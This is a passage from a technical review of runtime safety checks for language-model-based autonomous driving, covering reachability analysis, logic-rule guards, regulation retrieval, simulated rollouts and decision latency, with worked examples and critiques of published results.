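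Many human drivers fail even the lenient version. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German highways. About 63 percent kept the safe distance throughout, 78 percent kept to the speed limit, and 37 percent obeyed every rule tested. Fewer drivers would have passed with Lin and colleagues' values, which always require a longer gap. Lin and colleagues therefore left the formalized rules out of their tests on recorded traffic, which compared the model's choices with human drivers'.

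As a formula, the rule reads

G(precedes(lead, ego) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, lead))

where the arrow means "if … then". The version by Maierhofer and colleagues has an exception for cut-ins: if another car moves in too close ahead, the ego vehicle has three seconds to restore the distance. Lin and colleagues omit this exception from their printed formula for simplicity. A checker built from that formula alone would reject every proposal as soon as another car cut in.

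### Approaching a traffic light

Lin and colleagues work through one decision in full. The ego vehicle is approaching an intersection with traffic lights in a German town at 7.7 m/s, about 28 km/h, and is already braking at 2.1 m/s². There is a vehicle ahead and a second lane to the right. The passenger's command is "drive faster". The check covers 25 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 2.5 seconds. GPT-4o ranks three pairs:

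1. ACCELERATE and RIGHT-LANE
2. KEEP and RIGHT-LANE
3. DECELERATE and FOLLOW-LANE

The first pair's reachable set is non-empty for most of the horizon, but it is very small at step 23 and empty at step 24, when the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covers every position that would otherwise be reachable. A check that stopped at 2.3 seconds would have accepted this pair, although every path the pair allows ends in a collision a tenth of a second later. The second pair's reachable set also becomes empty because of collisions.

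The third pair passes. Its reachable set stays non-empty when each of the other vehicles follows its most likely path, and a planner finds a trajectory inside it. The set also stays non-empty under set-based prediction, which allows for everything the other vehicles might do.

Lin and colleagues then add the three traffic rules, and the third set also becomes empty. The ego vehicle is going so fast that it would have to brake hard to satisfy the distance rule, which requires enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. (With their values, the safe distance at 7.7 m/s behind a stationary car is 8.0 m.) The rule against abrupt braking forbids braking that hard. All three proposals have failed, so the fallback brings the car to a standstill.

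The car ends up braking much as GPT-4o's third proposal would have, but harder. The fallback can legally brake hard because Lin and colleagues define a justification for abrupt braking as the execution of a fallback. A proposal from the language model can't have that justification, however urgent the situation. Anyone who counts rejections would record three bad proposals here, though the third was a sensible maneuver.

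Maierhofer and colleagues wrote the braking rule differently, so that hard braking behind another car does not count as unnecessary if the safe distance is already lost. This would let a car that is too close brake hard, but the car would still violate the distance rule until the gap had grown. Because that rule must hold "always", the formula would fail at the first step. To accept the third proposal in such a case, SANDRA would also need a recovery period like the one for cut-ins.

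German law is more flexible than either formula. Both rules come from § 4(1), whose second sentence permits hard braking for a compelling reason. In a case about a fox, a local court, AG Pfaffenhofen (2022), ruled that hard braking must protect something at least as valuable as the people and property that the rule protects from rear-end collisions. A small animal that poses no danger to the car does not meet that test. Avoiding a crash with the vehicle ahead would presumably be a compelling reason. So when Lin and colleagues call the third proposal legally unsafe, they are describing a conflict between their formulas, and a German court might well find that braking hard was legal.

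### Two ways to predict the other vehicles

The reachable set depends on where the other vehicles will be. Lin and colleagues use set-based prediction to determine which states involve a collision, and most-likely prediction to determine which states break a traffic rule. Applying the distance rule to the worst-case position of the car ahead would count an emergency stop twice, because the rule's formula already allows for one.

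They also test a version that checks for collisions against the most likely predicted motion of other vehicles. In highway-env, this version assumes that every other car keeps its current speed. In tests on recorded traffic, it uses the path that each vehicle actually drove, which would not be available in advance in real driving.

The choice of prediction can reverse a result. In the single-lane example, with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and 10 m behind a car doing 14 m/s, DECELERATE passed because the other car was assumed to hold its speed. Lin and colleagues' set-based prediction includes the possibility that the other car brakes at up to 12 m/s². If it brakes that hard, the ego vehicle hits it after 1.1 seconds, even with full braking from the start, so the reachable set is empty for every action that stays in the lane.

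Set-based regions grow quickly. After 1.6 seconds, a car that started at 20 m/s could be 15 m behind the position it would have reached at constant speed. After three seconds, it could have stopped 43 m behind its constant-speed position. It could also have accelerated, so the region extends forward too. With a long horizon, these regions would cover most of a busy road and leave the ego vehicle no room to move. This is probably why Lin and colleagues check only 1.6 seconds ahead with set-based prediction in highway-env, and three seconds ahead with most-likely prediction.

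Some runs with most-likely prediction ended in collisions, but none with set-based prediction did. However, the other cars in highway-env rarely come close to worst-case behavior, so these runs barely test the stronger, set-based method.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Lin and colleagues describe SANDRA's decisions as provably safe, but this guarantee is conditional. The car will not collide if the system has the correct positions and speeds of all relevant vehicles, those vehicles stay inside their predicted regions, a drivable trajectory exists inside the car's reachable sets and the car follows it, and a verified fallback is ready for after the horizon. For legal safety, the formulas must also express the law correctly.

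Whether the condition on positions and speeds holds depends on the sensors. Lin and colleagues take the predicted regions of other vehicles as given, and highway-env supplies exact positions. Althoff and Dolan's earlier *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* included sensor noise, disturbances and partly unknown starting positions in the calculation. SANDRA could do the same, but the regions would be larger and it would reject more maneuvers. Neither approach helps with a vehicle that the sensors miss completely, unless the prediction separately allows for hidden traffic.

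The predicted regions depend on assumptions about other drivers, such as the acceleration limit of 12 m/s². Set-based methods can also use traffic rules to keep the regions small, as Irani Liu and colleagues note. Lin and colleagues promise that the fallback avoids collisions as long as other road users behave legally. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that a car's compliance with traffic rules can be fully controlled unless other road users break them. This is a reasonable basis for deciding who is liable for a crash, but it gives passengers less assurance when another driver runs a red light.

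The fallback condition is the easiest to overlook, because a maneuver can pass the set-based check when a crash may already be unavoidable. Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, 12 m apart, and the language model proposes DECELERATE. If the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s², the gap is still 4.3 m when the check ends after 1.6 seconds, so the proposal passes. Half a second later, the ego vehicle is still braking at its limit when it hits the other car at about 7.5 m/s.

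The safe-distance rule would have caught this, because it accounts for both cars' motion until they stop and requires a gap of 24.7 m. Without the rule, the fallback has to provide the protection. Lin and colleagues call for a fail-safe trajectory, computed in parallel, that leads to an *invariably safe state*, which stays safe indefinitely. Their example is a car that has pulled onto the highway shoulder and stopped.

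With such a trajectory always available, the safety argument no longer depends on the length of the horizon. The car starts a new maneuver only if it can finish the checked part and still reach an invariably safe state from there. If the next check finds no such maneuver, the car carries out the last fallback that passed. The car therefore always has a safe plan. This property is called recursive feasibility, and Wang and colleagues' planner lacks it. The guarantee holds only if the car has a safe plan at the start, and a car that begins 12 m behind another at 20 m/s does not have one in its own lane.

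In highway-env, the fallback is only the strengthened SLOWER action, and Lin and colleagues do not report checking beforehand that it leads to an invariably safe state. They lower the target speed by 15 m/s and give the speed controller a time constant of 0.6 seconds. A controller that brakes in proportion to the difference in speed would initially brake at 15 / 0.6 = 25 m/s², about four times the limit used in the reachability calculation. Unless another part of the simulation limits the deceleration, the simulated car relied on much stronger brakes than an ordinary car has.

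## Testing a vision-language model's choice with logical rules

The motion planner and the reachability check both start with numerical data on the position, speed and predicted path of every nearby vehicle. A vision-language model that drives from camera images doesn't come with this data, and it often answers in a sentence, such as "the car is slowing down to stop", instead of picking one of five maneuvers. To check that answer, a program must first convert both the scene and the answer into a form it can compare.

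The systems in this section convert the scene and the model's chosen maneuver into *predicates*, statements that are either true or false. "There is a stop sign" is a predicate about the scene, and "the ego vehicle accelerates" is one about the car. Logical rules then connect the scene predicates to the car predicates.

### From a camera image to a constraint

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, give a simple example of such a rule: if a cyclist is approaching in front, the ego vehicle should stop or slow down. In their notation this is

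Front_Center_Bicycle_Approach(cyclist) ⇒ Decelerate(ego) ∨ Stop(ego)

where ∨ means "or".

A perception network finds the objects in the front camera's image and estimates each one's type, relative position and direction of movement. If it finds a bicycle approaching in the front-center region, the predicate on the left becomes true, and the rule then allows the car only to slow down or stop. Another program translates the vision-language model's answer into a predicate. "Continue straight at the current speed" becomes Keep, which is not a permitted action, so the proposal fails the check.

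Only the final comparison is exact. If the network misses the bicycle or misjudges which way it is moving, no constraint is applied, and even "accelerate" passes the check.

The rule also contains no distances. Suppose the car is traveling at 10 m/s and a cyclist 30 m away is riding straight toward it at 5 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car with about 13 m to spare. If it braked at 1 m/s², it would reach the cyclist 2.2 seconds later at nearly 8 m/s. Both count as Decelerate, so both satisfy the rule. A reachability check would distinguish them, but it would need the cyclist's position to within a meter or so. Predicates require much less of the camera, and they can express things that have no geometry, such as a red light or a sign that forbids left turns.

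### Weighing rules against each other

Traffic rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict, and detectors make mistakes. A *Markov logic network* handles this by giving each rule a weight instead of treating it as absolute. It assigns a probability to every *world*, meaning every complete assignment of true and false to the predicates:

P(world) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ w_k · n_k)

Here w_k is the weight of rule k, n_k is the number of instances of that rule that the world satisfies, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum of the counts n_k plus a constant.

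Suppose a network has two rules. The cyclist rule has weight 3. The other has weight 1 and favors whatever the language model proposed. One cyclist is approaching, the model has proposed accelerating, and the network compares three actions:

| Action | Cyclist rule (weight 3) | Proposal rule (weight 1) | exp(sum) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | broken | satisfied | e¹ ≈ 2.72 | 11.4% |
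| Keep speed | broken | broken | e⁰ = 1 | 4.2% |
| Slow down | satisfied | broken | e³ ≈ 20.09 | 84.4% |

Slowing down has the highest probability, so the network's result conflicts with the proposal. With two approaching cyclists, the cyclist rule has two instances. Slowing down satisfies both, which raises its score to e⁶ ≈ 403 and its probability to 99 percent.

The outcome depends on the weights. If the cyclist rule had a weight of 0.5, slowing down would score only e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and accelerating toward a cyclist would be the most probable action. SANDRA, by contrast, removes any state that breaks a traffic rule from the reachable set, regardless of other factors that favor it.

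### SafeAuto

In *SafeAuto*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a Markov logic network to check a vision-language model's choices on two sets of recorded drives, BDD-X and DriveLM. BDD-X pairs short videos with descriptions of what the driver did and why, and DriveLM is a set of questions about driving scenes.

The team took its rules from the California Driver Handbook. GPT-4o rewrote the handbook's passages as sentences of the form "When [conditions], you should/should not [action]", then turned those sentences into logical formulas. The team trained an object detector, YOLOv8, on about 23 minutes of footage from San Diego to recognize traffic lights and signs.

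Few of the resulting formulas are traffic rules. Of the 35 for BDD-X, only ten concern lights and signs. Sixteen favor the action that the language model proposed, as in the example above. The remaining nine concern the car's recent movement. One favors keeping speed or accelerating if the car has been accelerating, which helps predict what a driver will do next but has little to do with safety. The team learned the weights from recorded drives and from simulated combinations of predicates, including rare and dangerous ones.

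At each decision, the network finds the most probable action. If that action contradicts the model's proposal, SafeAuto changes the question and queries the model again. On BDD-X, SafeAuto adds a suggestion such as "The ego vehicle should stop." On DriveLM, where the model picks from a list of answers, SafeAuto deletes the options that conflict with the network's result.

SafeAuto can't apply the cyclist rule, because its predicates cover lights, signs, lane markings and the car's own movement but no other road users. Some of its existing rules are also weak. At a red light, the BDD-X formula forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding. It doesn't require the car to stop, so driving through at a steady speed satisfies it. The DriveLM version only forbids driving fast. No formula uses the predicate for a pedestrian-crossing sign.

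The check's measured effect was small. On BDD-X, the basic model's proposals broke traffic rules 11.64 percent of the time. Better training and a retrieval system, which shows the model similar past drives, lowered this to 5.90 percent, and the check lowered it to 4.50 percent. On DriveLM, the rate fell from 1.03 to 0.75 percent, or from about seven cases to five if the rate covers all 685 test examples. If Zhang, Yang and colleagues counted violations with their own formulas, these figures omit cases of driving through a red light at a steady speed.

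Adding the check raised accuracy on BDD-X, measured as agreement with the human driver's action, from 91.00 to 92.18 percent. Limiting the network to the five most common predicates about lights, signs and recent movement lowered accuracy to 87.75 percent, which is worse than with no check. The network evidently overruled good proposals because it had incomplete information about the scene.

The predicates were far more useful for retrieval. The retrieval system left accuracy at about 60 percent without them but raised it to 91 percent when they were included.

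### GuardAD and the last four steps

GuardAD, published in May 2026, adds predicates that SafeAuto lacks for the cyclist rule. These describe whether other road users are present in regions around the car and how they are moving. GuardAD also has predicates for the car's own action and for lights and signs. It adds memory of earlier images as well. A detector may find a cyclist in three successive images and lose them in the fourth, when a van passes in between. A checker that uses only one image at a time would then drop the constraint, though the cyclist is still there.

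GuardAD's Markov logic network therefore uses rules that link the constraints of the past four steps to the constraint that should hold now. It counts how many instances of each rule the recent history satisfies, multiplies each count by the rule's weight and applies the same exponential formula.

Suppose every past step with an approaching cyclist adds 0.8 to the score for "the car must slow down or stop", and every step without one adds 0.8 to the score for "no constraint". If the detector saw the cyclist in three of the four steps, the scores are 2.4 and 0.8, and the constraint has a probability of e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^0.8) ≈ 83 percent. If it saw the cyclist in only one step, the probability is 17 percent. With these invented weights, the memory keeps the constraint probable despite one missed detection, but it also delays the reaction to a cyclist who has just appeared.

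The printed formula makes that delay slightly worse, because the probability depends only on the four earlier steps, not the current one. A cyclist who first appears in the latest image would have no effect until the next decision. But according to the surrounding text, the network refines the current state, so the program may well include the current step.

If the proposal violates a constraint, GuardAD re-queries the model. GPT-4o words the constraint as an instruction, for example "Red light detected. Only actions that stop or decelerate are allowed", and GuardAD adds this to the prompt. In the procedure that Zhang, Yue and colleagues describe, the second answer goes ahead without another check. The logic can therefore detect a bad first proposal, but it cannot prevent a bad second one. (They also tried forcing a stop, which lowered the accident rate further but hurt the model's other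 answers.)

### What the accident rates measure

The main results come from *VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well models reason about crashes involving vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. It contains 1,000 dashcam videos of accidents and about 6,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Kim and colleagues found that models did reasonably well on what is visible in the videos but struggled with why an accident happened and whether anyone could have prevented it.

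Zhang, Yue and colleagues tested three driving models: DriveLM (which shares its name with the dataset), Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD. They report an average accident rate of 68.76 percent without a guard and a reduction of 32.07 percentage points with GuardAD, to about 37 percent. The individual rates are as follows, in percent:

| Model | Judge | No guard | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 64.13 | 56.14 | 35.61 |
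| DriveLM | Qwen-3 | 81.28 | 61.89 | 32.80 |
| Dolphins | GPT-4o | 89.33 | 67.17 | 32.50 |
| Dolphins | Qwen-3 | 92.35 | 75.55 | 41.44 |
| EM-VLM4AD | GPT-4o | 53.92 | 50.01 | 43.05 |
| EM-VLM4AD | Qwen-3 | 56.33 | 52.78 | 49.09 |

The accident rates in this experiment come from the judgments of two language models rather than from counted crashes. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 read the driving models' answers and judged whether each case would end in an accident. Their rates for DriveLM without GuardAD differed by 17 points. GPT-4o also wrote the instructions that GuardAD added to the prompt, so it was judging answers it had influenced. Qwen-3 didn't have that conflict, and its judgments showed an even larger average reduction in the accident rate, 35.54 points, so the improvement is less likely to be only GPT-4o's bias. But either judge could rate an answer as safe because it says the car will stop,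 even if the car could not have stopped in time.

Every video contains an accident, so the benchmark also can't measure how often a checker stops the car unnecessarily. A checker that required braking in every scene would probably score very well.

The answers may also depend less on the video than one would hope. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models the VRU-Accident questions without the videos. From the wording alone, the models answered 46.9 percent correctly on average, compared with 62.6 percent with the videos and 25 percent expected from guessing. GuardAD guarded different models, and this test measured multiple-choice accuracy instead of accident rates.

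One experiment supports including other road users in the rules. With only the predicates for the ego vehicle and traffic rules, GuardAD lowered DriveLM's accident rate from 64.13 to 48.32 percent, according to GPT-4o. With only those for other road users, the rate fell to 53.47 percent. The full system reached 35.61 percent, so each group of predicates seems to catch cases the other misses.

All 15 accident rates that the paper reports under deliberate attacks on the models differ from the corresponding normal rates by a whole number of percentage points. For instance, DriveLM's rate is 64.13 percent normally and 83.13, 81.13 and 82.13 percent under the three attacks. Independent measurements to two decimal places would almost never produce this pattern, and the description of the experiment gives no reason for it. Until someone explains it or repeats the experiment, the attack results deserve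 little weight.

### CARLA and the driver study

Zhang, Yue and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. With GuardAD, DriveLM's route success rate rose from 8.46 to 12.32 percent. They report the relative improvement, 45.60 percent, but this amounts to fewer than four more successful routes in every hundred, and almost nine in ten routes still failed. The test is still better evidence than the judged accident rates, because the simulator carried out the decisions.

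In the driver study, an experienced driver sat in a real vehicle connected to CARLA while a simulated pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane. The driver hit the pedestrian in seven of 20 trials (35 percent). The researchers then gave the recorded observations to DriveLM, with and without GuardAD. They counted collisions in 13 trials (65 percent) for DriveLM alone and in eight (40 percent) for DriveLM with GuardAD.

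They scored the two models offline. A trial counted as a collision if DriveLM did not answer "Stop" and GuardAD did not trigger a stop within the 2.5 seconds before the recorded collision time. Under this rule GuardAD can remove collisions but not add them, and a guard that always triggered a stop would get a perfect score. A stop command half a second before impact apparently also counts as a success, although a car moving at 10 m/s needs 1.7 seconds to stop even when braking at 6 m/s². The human driver had to avoid the pedestrian, so the similar collision counts, seven and eight, do not show that the guarded model reacts almost as well as a person.

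### Using the rules in training instead

Having a guard reject the same mistake repeatedly takes time, so one could instead train the model not to make it. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, did this with three rules from the UK Highway Code: suitable speed, following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations. A second vision-language model, which they left unchanged, extracts the predicates from each image. A logic program called PyReason works out which rules apply. The system then projects the car's motion a short way ahead and rewards actions that obey those rules.

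The share of rule checks that the driving model passed on recorded CARLA scenes rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent. Its compliance with the priority rule changed the most. The model never slowed down when it had to give way after ordinary training on example drives, but it always did after the best version of the rule-based training. It still broke the following-distance rule about 6 percent of the time, and it braked more and accelerated less than models trained with two other methods.

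Like the cyclist rule, the priority rule only requires the car to start slowing down. The same vision-language model supplied the predicates for training and testing, so a cyclist it failed to detect would be missing from both and would not lower the pass rate. This approach also has no check while the car is driving, so nothing blocks the action when the trained model breaks a rule.

### DriveReg: letting a language model read the law

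Every system so far uses a short list of rules, chosen in advance, from one jurisdiction. SafeAuto applied California's rules to DriveLM's scenes, which come from nuScenes recordings made in Boston and Singapore. Cars in Singapore drive on the left and may not turn on a red light, which is often allowed in the United States.

DriveReg, the system presented in *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), checks actions against the text of traffic regulations instead of formulas. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes a search query. A retrieval program compares the query with the local regulations, first by paragraph and then by sentence, and returns the closest matches. GPT-4o then decides which of these apply and judges whether each candidate action is legal and whether it also follows the non-binding safety advice. DriveReg keeps only actions that meet both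 conditions, and GPT-4o names the rules behind each judgment.

Nobody would have to write a predicate or formula in advance for the approaching cyclist. If the scene description mentions the cyclist, the program can search the local code and the driver's manual for passages about cyclists. The sources for Boston also include twelve court cases. Formulas usually leave out such material, and the German ruling on braking for a fox is another example. Cai and colleagues' test set covers 562 rules, compared with ten on lights and signs in SafeAuto's BDD-X network.

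The set has 500 scenarios from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, of which 360 are written descriptions and 140 are real scenes with camera images. In the hardest written cases, GPT-4o alone correctly judged the legality of 86 percent of actions, while DriveReg correctly judged 99 percent. With real images, DriveReg's accuracy fell to between 91 and 95 percent depending on the city, compared with 84 to 91 percent for GPT-4o alone. Some errors came from perception, such as mistaking a solid lane line for a broken one, and looking up the law can't correct these.

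These accuracy figures don't distinguish between forbidding a legal action, which delays the car, and permitting an illegal one, which can cause a crash. The difference matters considerably in Singapore, where DriveReg misjudged the legality of 9 percent of actions in real scenes.

GPT-4o also helped write SafeAuto's rules, but only once, before any driving. A person can read those 35 formulas, notice that the one for red lights doesn't require a stop, and correct it. The same predicates and weights then always produce the same result. In DriveReg, GPT-4o interprets the law again at every decision. Its explanations let a person find a mistake afterwards, but no one can list in advance the situations in which it will permit something illegal.

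DriveReg takes about two seconds per decision, or one second without the explanation. Cai and colleagues tried it in a real car in Los Angeles, where it handled a pedestrian crossing and a "No Turn on Red" sign correctly. A human drove throughout, and the system had no control over the car.

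## Testing by simulated rollout, and the problem of slow decisions

The cyclist rule accepts any braking, however gentle, because it doesn't calculate where the car will be a moment later. In a *rollout*, a program does this by simulating a maneuver for a short time from the vehicles' current positions and speeds, then checks the outcome.

*Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts to choose between milder and stronger versions of a maneuver. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, picks one of seven *action templates*: stop, speed up, slow down, maintain speed, change lanes left, change lanes right, or "normal behavior", which means following the lane. Most templates have three variants, such as soft, medium and hard braking. Normal behavior has four, ranging from holding speed to stopping. A *world model*, a neural network trained to predict how a traffic scene changes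 after a given action, simulates one second of each variant. A fixed rule scores the predictions. CARLA's Traffic Manager, the program that usually drives the simulator's background cars, then carries out the best-scoring variant.

### The scoring rule

Each variant receives a cost, and the lowest cost wins:

C = p_crit + p_dist + p_lane

Let d_min be the smallest predicted distance to another road user during the rollout. The critical penalty p_crit is 100 if d_min is below 3 m and zero otherwise. The distance penalty is

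p_dist = max(0, 8 − d_min)²

with distances in meters. The lane penalty depends on l_max, the largest sideways offset. It is 8 · max(0, l_max − 1.5) if the car should stay in its lane and 2 · max(0, l_max − 2.8) if it is changing lanes.

Suppose DeepSeek has chosen to slow down behind another car, and the world model predicts closest distances of 2.5 m for soft braking, 5 m for medium and 7 m for hard. If the car stays near the center of its lane, the costs are 100 + 5.5² ≈ 130, 3² = 9 and 1² = 1, so the car brakes hard. The formula does not reward progress. Variants that keep at least 8 m away from everything all tie with a cost of zero.

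This rule ranks variants but rarely rejects any. If DeepSeek chooses a left lane change and all three variants pass within 3.1 m of another car, each gets a penalty of about 24, but the system still executes one of them rather than trying a different template. Only the hard rules can overrule DeepSeek's choice. They brake when a frontal collision is imminent, and they override the result when every variant crosses a critical threshold. If the rollout itself fails, the system executes the medium variant, if there is one, without checking it. SANDRA instead uses its fallback when it has no verified maneuver.

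### What changes when the predictor is learned

The planner and the reachability check use written equations and stated assumptions about other vehicles. A learned world model predicts the future with no bound on its error. The scoring rule is still easy to read, but it scores the predicted future, so it does not penalize a collision that the world model fails to predict.

Sun and colleagues measured an average position error of 0.34 m over the predicted second and 0.85 m at its end, on data kept out of training. They argue that the predictions only have to put the variants in the right order, which is reasonable because an error that affects all variants equally leaves the order unchanged. But they didn't measure how often the order was right, and the hard override depends on absolute distances. With an error of 0.85 m, a predicted distance of 3.5 m could really be 2.65 m, which is below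 the critical threshold.

The training set comes from driving by an expert program such as Traffic Manager, with random disturbances, and deliberately keeps the moments just before collisions and lane departures. That should help where the ranking matters most. However, Traffic Manager also drove the other cars in the tests, so the results provide little evidence about performance around drivers who behave differently.

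The one-second horizon is a problem even with perfect predictions. Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead. After a second at constant speed, 20 m remain, which is more than the 8 m margin, so the rollout doesn't penalize maintaining speed. But stopping from 20 m/s takes 33 m at 6 m/s², so braking can no longer prevent the crash. The car can stop within 8 m only at speeds up to about 35 km/h, so the margin suits slow city streets. The system also calculates a separate risk score from the current gap and time to collision, but this situation scores two points, and the system needs three to leave its lowest-risk mode. Traffic Manager might well brake anyway because it keeps its own following distance, but the rollout would not have contributed to that decision.

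### Results in CARLA

Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with random starting points and destinations, among 30 other vehicles and eight pedestrians. Every driver received exact positions from the simulator. MADA, in the last row, is an earlier language-model driver whose modular design Sun and colleagues built on.

| Driver | Average route completion | Reached destination | Episodes with a collision | Hard braking per route |
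|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.05% | 51.10% | 0.20% | 24.58 |
| Without world-model check | 61.21% | 30.20% | 0.40% | 207.41 |
| Traffic Manager alone | 46.47% | 13.40% | 16.00% | 33.80 |
| MADA | 21.88% | 22.40% | 53.00% | 289.40 |

With the world model, collisions fell from four to two in a thousand episodes. The paper presents this as halving the collision rate, but chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about one time in three. The gains in progress and smoothness are much clearer. Stop-sign violations rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per route, far more than the extra distance would explain.

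The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking variants either, because removing the world model also removes Traffic Manager's hints about nearby dangers and the feedback in DeepSeek's next prompt. According to Sun and colleagues, Traffic Manager tends to act conservatively without those hints, which may be why this version collided so rarely and made so little progress. The MADA figures also need an explanation. Average completion should not be lower than the arrival rate, because a car that reaches its destination has completed essentially its whole route.

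### PlanAgent: simulate, score and try again

*PlanAgent* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) had already placed a simulation between a language model and the car, using written equations for the motion. GPT-4V receives an overhead map of the scene and a short text. It reasons about which maneuver to make, then writes code that sets the parameters of a standard car-following formula: the lane to follow, the vehicle to stay behind, the speed limit, and the maximum acceleration and braking.

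PlanAgent simulates this plan for a short time, assuming that the other vehicles hold their speed, and computes a score from measures such as collisions and comfort. If the score is at least 0.75, the car follows the plan. Otherwise, GPT-4V writes a new one. The check runs at most three times per decision, and after that the car follows the last plan even if it failed. This is a serious weakness in a safety checker, because three failures in a row probably mean that the situation is difficult.

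Zheng and colleagues tested PlanAgent in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving in four cities. On a set of unusually hard scenarios in which other traffic reacted to the car, it scored 76.82 out of 100, compared with 74.08 without the simulation and retry. The nuPlan score combines collisions with comfort, progress and similarity to human driving, so the difference doesn't measure crashes avoided. They also don't report how often a plan failed, or how often the car used a failed plan after every retry had failed.

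### How long the models take

GPT-4V took 5.57 seconds per call in PlanAgent, so three attempts would take nearly 17 seconds. Other systems of that generation were also slow. Wang and colleagues report 1.7 seconds for their GPT-4 system, which is checked by a planner, and 55.5 seconds for Drive Like a Human, and call both unrealistic for real driving. The 1.7 seconds is probably an average over all control steps. If so, each call took about seven or eight seconds, because GPT-4 answered on only one step in five.

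More recently, *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) reports how long several models took to choose highway-env's actions directly. The table converts each time into the distance a car covers at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the highest speed Lin and colleagues allow in SANDRA.

| Source | Model or program | Average time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4V | 5.57 s | 167 m |
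| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5.56 s | 167 m |
| Lin and colleagues | small local Qwen3 | 0.67 s | 20 m |
| Lin and colleagues | reachability check | 0.033 s | 1 m |
| Qiu and Schotten | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 20.31 s | 609 m |
| Qiu and Schotten | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 s | 62 m |
| Qiu and Schotten | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.97 s | 29 m |
| Qiu and Schotten | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 s | 8 m |

Newer models do not reliably respond faster. Llama-3.2-3B responded the fastest, but it drove at an average of 9.5 km/h on a highway, so its quick responses were of little use.

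The check takes hardly any time. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), another driving system with a separate verifier, checking one trajectory takes 12 milliseconds and checking a batch takes 79. SANDRA's program could test all twelve action pairs in less time than the language model needed to rank three.

In GuardAD, Zhang and colleagues query the model again after a rejection, so a rejected decision takes at least about twice as long as an accepted one. The delay is therefore longest when the first proposal was dangerous. SANDRA avoids the second call by using a ranked list.

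### Simulators that wait

These delays hardly affect the published driving results, because the simulation usually pauses until the model answers. In highway-env, SANDRA makes a decision every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, but GPT-4o takes 5.56 seconds to answer, so the simulator has to pause for each decision. On a real road with the same schedule, every GPT-4o answer would arrive too late, and SANDRA's rule for late answers would keep the car in its fallback. The nuPlan simulator must have paused too, since PlanAgent called GPT-4V every two seconds of simulated time.

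By default, CARLA runs asynchronously, so traffic keeps moving while the driving program computes. Sun and colleagues used synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the program at every step, and they report no response times. Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* that publicly released driving agents based on language models either slow the simulator down or repeat old commands between calls to the model.

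A test can include the delay without running in real time. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes one method for synchronous CARLA. If the model needs longer than one simulation step, the car skips the decisions it would have missed and holds its previous steering, throttle and brake. *SWIFT* (2026) reports the effect of a similar delay on a driving model over 220 routes, repeated with three random seeds. The driving score was 75.62 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.24 with 0.5 seconds, and 11.32 with 1 second. At the 1-second delay, fewer than 1% of routes were successful.

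The same delay should affect a maneuver-based system less. In the *SWIFT* test, the car held a fixed steering angle, which soon takes a car off the road in a bend. If a car is still carrying out "keep the lane", its controller continues to steer and can react to the vehicle ahead.

But a proposed maneuver can also be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose GPT-4o proposes LANE_LEFT because there is a gap beside the car, and traffic in that lane is moving 5 m/s faster than the car. When the answer arrives five and a half seconds later, the gap is 28 m further ahead and another vehicle may be alongside. A checker that uses the positions from the prompt could approve a lane change into that vehicle. If it used current positions, it would reject the change, but the car would have waited all that time for a proposal it can't use.

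For this reason, the order of operations in Reason–Imagine–Act is unsuitable for real roads. The published algorithm records the scene, calls DeepSeek, and only then runs the emergency check on the recorded scene. On a real road, emergency braking would have to wait for the language model and then respond to old data. Running the check continuously and independently of DeepSeek would solve both problems.

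*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports the delay in a real Toyota Corolla. General-purpose models drove the car around a course of traffic cones at up to 3.5 m/s, about 13 km/h, by choosing steering and speed directly. In an early version, the models instead submitted a path, and a program checked it. During one development run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning. The program then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path.

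After each rejection, the model needed another full turn, while the car either stood still or kept driving. Ramabadran and colleagues therefore replaced most rejections with limits, so the program reduces an excessive steering command to the largest permitted value. They also gave every command an expiry time, after which the car brakes. This works for steering in an empty parking lot with a safety driver on board. But no milder version of a lane change into an occupied lane would be safe, so a checker must still be able to refuse it.

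### Steins;Gate Drive: a decision that can expire

Calling the model less often reduces the delay. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) skips the driving model on about 71 percent of steps and continues with the existing plan, while a controller reacts to current observations. This cut the average computing time of one model, SimLingo, from 539 to 281 milliseconds per step. The car then needs a way to tell when the existing plan no longer fits the traffic, and Qiu and Schotten work out that part in detail.

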